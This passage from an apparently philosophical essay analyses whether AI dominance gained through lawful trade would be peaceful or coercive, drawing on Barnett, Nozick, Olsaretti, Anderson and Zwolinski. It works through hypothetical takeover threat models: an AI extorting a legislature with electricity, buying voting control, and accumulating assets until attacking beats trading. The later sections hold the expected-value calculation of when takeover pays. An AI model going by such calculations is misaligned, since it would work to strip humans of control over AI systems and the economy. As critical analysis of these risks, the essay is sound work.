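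Bob is unlikely to sue over 80, so enforcement would probably depend on regulators or on lawyers who represent many users at once. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* discusses who might certify loyal agents, including a new professional association. Certifiers could withdraw their approval without going to court, but they would need access to the systems and independence from the companies that make them. If an AI were powerful enough to ignore a court, its loyalty would depend on how people had built it rather than on the legal duty.

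### Whether loyalty makes an exchange voluntary

Suppose a farmer uses a particular AI adviser because she couldn't run her farm without it. A well-enforced duty of loyalty would protect her from bad advice and hidden commissions, but it wouldn't give her an acceptable alternative, so on Olsaretti's account she would still be using the adviser non-voluntarily.

The duty matters more on Pettit's account, because the law would limit what the adviser could do to her and she wouldn't depend on the adviser's goodwill alone. The duty would reduce her domination only to the extent that she could get it enforced.

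Loyalty could also leave her with less control over her life if the adviser decided what was good for her. Lange tries to prevent this with a separate duty of good faith. In his example, a developer makes its assistant push back more often because the developer thinks this is better for users. It announces the change in advance and expects to lose business. Lange says this is still a breach, even if the developer is right, because users didn't authorise it to make that decision for them.

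Lange mentions Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who see fiduciary duties as a kind of contract and argue that they are the terms the two sides would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. Even if this is true, the farmer didn't actually agree to those terms. Their view also suggests that she should be able to agree to different ones, such as paying less for an adviser that takes commissions. The North Carolina bill wouldn't let her waive its protections. That seems sensible if she can't judge what she would be giving up, but then the law is protecting her interests by overriding her choice.

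## When AI dominance counts as peaceful and when as coercive

Fiduciary duties limit what an AI adviser may do with its power over a client, but not how much AI systems may buy from people they don't advise. These duties therefore can't settle whether AI dominance gained by buying would be peaceful.

### Barnett's case for a peaceful handover

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) calls human disempowerment peaceful if humans lose much of their relative wealth, influence and authority without major violence or catastrophe. It wouldn't be peaceful if AI systems stole all of humanity's wealth, made the atmosphere too hot to live in, or subverted law and politics so completely that humans lost all their rights.

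He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy. Industrialisation ended its dominance within a century or two, but many landowners invested in the new industries and prospered, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Humans could likewise lose their dominance while getting richer if AIs earned higher returns. Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and earn 3% a year, AIs own the other 1% and earn 10%, and both reinvest everything. After a century, humans are 19 times richer but own about 12% of the total.

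Barnett also thinks it would be wrong to prevent this just because AI systems aren't biological. We let children grow up and use their freedom to become powerful, and he would eventually give the same freedom to AI systems with minds that are sophisticated enough.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) makes the practical argument that legal rights make violence less attractive. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it steals them, it risks being deactivated, which would stop it from getting any more. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy them openly. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that wars between rational opponents come from failures of bargaining and not just from different values. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some compromise to fighting.

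Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under today's law, humans and AI systems will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose each side gets 50 if neither attacks, 60 if it alone attacks, 10 if only the other attacks, and 20 if both do. Attacking is always better by 10. If AI systems can own property and make contracts, peace might also bring each side a series of small trades worth 15 in total. A side that expects peace then gets 65 by keeping it and 60 by attacking. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade keeps the peace only if it is worth more than the 10 that a surprise attack would gain.

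A vast difference in power doesn't by itself prevent trade. Many people doubt this because humans don't trade with ants, but Barnett replies that we would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood if they would agree never to bite us. This would take fewer resources than wiping them out, and the only reason we don't do it is that mosquitoes can't make agreements. He presents this as a narrow point about trade, not a prediction about AI. However, the mosquitoes in his example have something to offer only because they can bite.

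### Extortion, poverty and control of the law

In the comments on Barnett's 2024 post, Steven Byrnes objects that a compromise can be extortion. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. On Fearon's reasoning, both sides would prefer a deal in which humans pay the AI not to release it. But the AI could demand a larger payment five minutes later. Byrnes also thinks AI systems could all gain by agreeing to kill humans and take their property.

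Barnett says most AI systems would have good reasons to obey a well-designed legal system, even if a few wanted to break it for its own sake. That is plausible for his paperclip-maker, which has roughly human abilities and can't easily escape punishment, but much less plausible for an AI that nobody can punish. Fearon's argument shows only that there will usually be a deal both sides prefer to war. In the earlier land example, the stronger party paid 10 for land worth 60 to its owner, and both preferred this to fighting.

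Another objection is that humans may have little left to sell. A commenter on a discussion thread started by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit worries that more than 90% of people could come to depend on welfare or charity and would lose their bargaining power along with their jobs. Barnett answers that people can live on interest, dividends, asset sales, government benefits, help from relatives, and jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

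Property would help those who have it, but many people own very little. Even owners could end up able to buy less land. In the example above, total wealth grows 157-fold in a century while human wealth grows 19-fold. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, humans can afford only about an eighth as much of it. Barnett's reply is more convincing for things whose supply AI systems can increase than for land.

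Property and benefits also depend on the law. Barnett has argued elsewhere that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society, yet the law protects her. He adds that AI systems would have reasons to preserve the rule of law, since newer systems will eventually make them obsolete and they will want to keep their property too. But a legal system can protect one group's property and not another's, as slave societies did, so AI systems could keep strict rules among themselves without extending them to humans.

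A different commenter in the thread thinks the central issue is violence, not labour. He argues that the powerful always needed ordinary people's labour but began treating them well only when firearms made mass armies worthwhile, so AI weapons could end the good treatment. Someone points out in reply that modern armies already need few people to run them but can suppress most unrest, and that economic power and culture help restrain these armies. The argument about firearms oversimplifies history, but it identifies a weakness in Barnett's argument, because people who live on dividends need someone willing to defend their claim to that income.

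*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* quotes a scenario that Barnett wrote in 2023. Humans retire and let AI systems run everything, keeping only nominal titles. The systems' values then drift until the systems stop listening to humans, which leads to human disempowerment or extinction. Barnett called this very bad at the time. He told Kulveit that the scenario is still his best guess about how things could go wrong, but that he should have distinguished AIs seizing power from humans giving it to them willingly. But in this scenario humans do hand over power willingly, and the harm comes later, when they can no longer take it back.

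### Farmland

A commenter asked Barnett about AI systems that lawfully buy farmland for other uses until many people can't provide for themselves. Suppose an acre produces food worth 100 a year, and an AI owner can earn 500 by covering it with solar panels. Ignoring farmers' other costs, food prices must rise fivefold before farming can compete. A family that spent 10% of its income on food would then have to spend half, and a family that spent 25% couldn't afford enough.

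Barnett says mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it, but he expects so much abundance that feeding everyone will be easy. His definition of a peaceful handover excludes stealing humanity's wealth but doesn't mention buying it, so it is unclear whether he would still call the handover peaceful if mass destitution followed.

The farmers who sold may have done so voluntarily on every account. It is harder to say whether the hungry, who sold nothing, voluntarily accept whatever terms the owners now set for food. On Nozick's definition they do if every purchase was within the buyer's rights. But Nozick also limits those rights. Nobody may acquire so much of something that others end up worse off than if it had never had an owner, even through a series of purchases that were each lawful. The owner of the only water hole in a desert, for example, may not charge whatever he likes. Nozick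 expected the limit to matter rarely, because private property makes people so much richer, but it seems to matter when people are starving.

Olsaretti would say the hungry accept the owners' terms non-voluntarily, since the alternative is going without food. Anderson would ask whether a few colluding owners control the land and use it to make people do things. If thousands of owners each bought a little land and want nothing from anyone, the result is a disaster, but Anderson's account doesn't clearly count it as coercion. On Zwolinski's factors, the lost options are vital and alternatives are few, but the compulsion is indirect.

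### Electricity

Suppose an AI company is a country's only supplier of electricity, and its contract is about to expire. The company will renew only if the legislature abolishes a tax on AI owners.

If the company has no duty to keep supplying power, Nozick's definition implies that the legislators agree voluntarily. Olsaretti would disagree, because the legislators vote for the change to keep hospitals and water pumps running. Anderson would call this coercion, because a single company controls something crucial and uses that control to get its way. The case also scores high on all three of Zwolinski's factors, because the legislators have to obey a particular demand.

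Companies already make milder demands of this kind. *Coercive Corporations* (Agterhuis, 2025), a student thesis, examines whether companies illegitimately distort a state's political autonomy when they threaten to leave unless it changes its policies. A country can usually manage after losing a car factory, but losing all its electricity is much worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thought that the power to coerce should belong to the whole people or a public official, with only a lesser form for heads of households. In this example, a private supplier has gained power over the public and its officials, who are supposed to hold the power to coerce.

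The demand is also a problem for anyone who equates "peaceful" with "lawful". Suppose the company next asks the legislature to give up its authority to take over power stations. If the legislature agrees, it will have fewer lawful ways to resist the company's later demands. Nozick could reply that he means moral rights, which legislators can't sell. Barnett's definition is less secure because it relies on legal and economic processes and rules out only the complete subversion of law and politics, so the company could stay within it by changing one law at a time.

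### Voting shares

Suppose an AI persuades millions of people to exchange their voting shares for non-voting shares with slightly higher dividends. Everything it says is true, and anyone who declines keeps a good income.

The sales involve little coercion on any of the four accounts. Nobody has violated the shareholders' rights, and they can comfortably refuse. They may still have a complaint if the AI chose its facts to keep them from thinking about who would control the companies. That would be manipulation and might invalidate their consent. If they understood that they were helping hand over control and wanted the dividends anyway, the individual sales are hard to criticise.

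### Assets that the buyer could seize

In the last case, an AI could take a farmer's land without punishment but buys it. As in the earlier land sale, it pays 10 instead of the 80 he could get if he could safely refuse.

As long as the AI doesn't threaten the farmer, the sale is voluntary on Nozick's account at either price. On Olsaretti's account, the price can matter because it helps show why he sells. If he gets 80, he may sell simply because he likes the offer. If he gets 10, he sells because he expects to lose the land anyway, and the sale is non-voluntary if losing it without payment would leave him unable to live decently.

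Anderson would consider whether the AI had given the farmer meaningful assurances that it wouldn't use force. Without them, he accepts 10 because of its power. Zwolinski's factors would make the sale at 10 a serious concern if the farmer needed the land to live, because he cannot keep it and is exposed to the AI's will. The sale could still be part of a peaceful handover by Barnett's definition, because there is no violence.

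| Case | Nozick | Olsaretti | Anderson | Zwolinski's factors | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Voluntary, unless the purchases exceed the limit on ownership | Non-voluntary for the hungry | Coercive if a few owners use their control | Vital options, few alternatives, indirect | Who removed the alternatives, and how |
| Electricity | Voluntary, unless the company must supply | Non-voluntary | Coercive | High on all three | Whether the state can get power elsewhere |
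| Voting shares | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not coercive | Low on all three | Whether sellers understood the terms |
| Land bought for 10 | Voluntary without a threat | Non-voluntary if the farmer needs the land | Coercive without assurances | High if he needs the land | What happens if he refuses |

The accounts agree about the shares, and they would mostly agree about the land if the AI openly threatened to take it from a farmer who couldn't live without it. They disagree most about the electricity, because the company can do enormous harm just by declining to sell. If there were a second supplier, the legislators could refuse, and most of that disagreement would disappear.

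### Consent to a series of trades

Each share sale can benefit the seller even though the sales together leave all the shareholders worse off. Suppose a company has 1,000 shareholders with one vote each, and an AI that gained control would reduce each shareholder's income by 5. The AI offers 1 per vote. A shareholder who sells gains 1, and her sale changes who controls the company only if exactly 500 others sell, which she will probably think very unlikely. If everyone reasons the same way and sells, the AI pays 1,000 and takes 5,000, so each shareholder loses 4 overall. Nobody has lied to them, and they may all have understood what was happening.

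*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes a similar problem in international politics. When a powerful country pressures a foreign company, the company takes less account of the wider consequences of giving in than its own government would. The powerful country can exploit this difference to build its power.

Nozick argued that if people start with fair shares and trade freely, the result is fair too. In his example, a million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The fans chose to pay, and everyone else still has what they had before. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the fans might not want Chamberlain to have the power that comes with the money, and that people not yet born had no say.

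Cohen's objection is stronger in the AI cases, because people outside the exchange don't keep what they had. A family that can no longer afford food has the same income as before, but that income buys much less. The family never agreed to the land sales, so it still has a complaint even though the farmers consented.

The sellers' consent also covers less than it seems to. A shareholder who sells because she expects the AI to gain control anyway has agreed to a price of 1 for her vote, but not to the change of control. Someone who takes a seat in a lifeboat likewise hasn't agreed to the ship's sinking.

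On Olsaretti's account, a series of trades can begin with voluntary ones and end with non-voluntary ones. The first farmers to sell could have kept farming and lived well. The last ones might sell because the local mill, market and vet have closed and they can no longer support themselves. The earlier sales remain voluntary, but that doesn't make the later ones voluntary.

One remedy is to let people decide on the whole series of trades instead of only their own. Suppose no buyer may acquire more than 30% of the votes unless a majority of shareholders approves. A shareholder would then be choosing between losing 4 and keeping what she has, so she would vote against. A similar rule could work for farmland. But somebody has to enforce the limit, and it would do little good if the buyer could get the legislature to repeal it by threatening to cut off the electricity.

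### A verdict or a scale

A court deciding whether to cancel a sale and a government deciding whether it may respond with force both need a yes-or-no answer. The disadvantage is that a small difference can reverse the answer, as it did for the patient planner who kept the worker just above what she needed.

The three factors in *Are Markets Coercive?* instead allow concern to increase gradually. One end of such a scale could be the euvoluntary exchange, an ideal described in Liberty Matters in which both sides would be only marginally worse off without a deal. Distance from this ideal measures how much someone depends on a deal, but it doesn't show whether anybody has wronged them. For example, a patient who buys a life-saving drug at a fair price is also far from the ideal.

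A party has a decisive strategic advantage when it could completely dominate the world. This advantage depends on what the party can do, so calling the purchases that led to it peaceful doesn't make it any less dangerous. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that many classic arguments about AI risk assume AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI has a harder choice between seeking power and cooperating.

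Lawful purchases can change whether an AI does better by trading or attacking. Suppose it expects to gain 60 from continued trade, 100 from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%, so at 20% the AI does better by trading. But if it uses its profits to buy power stations and chip factories, the chance might rise to 50%. Humans would also have less left to sell, so the value of future trade might fall to 40. The AI would then do better by attacking, with an expected gain of 50.

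In this example, a yes-or-no test would classify every transaction before the attack as peaceful. A graded test could show the danger growing as humans lost important assets and found it harder to refuse. But it wouldn't set a limit on sales, so humans would have to choose one themselves, preferably while they could still enforce it.
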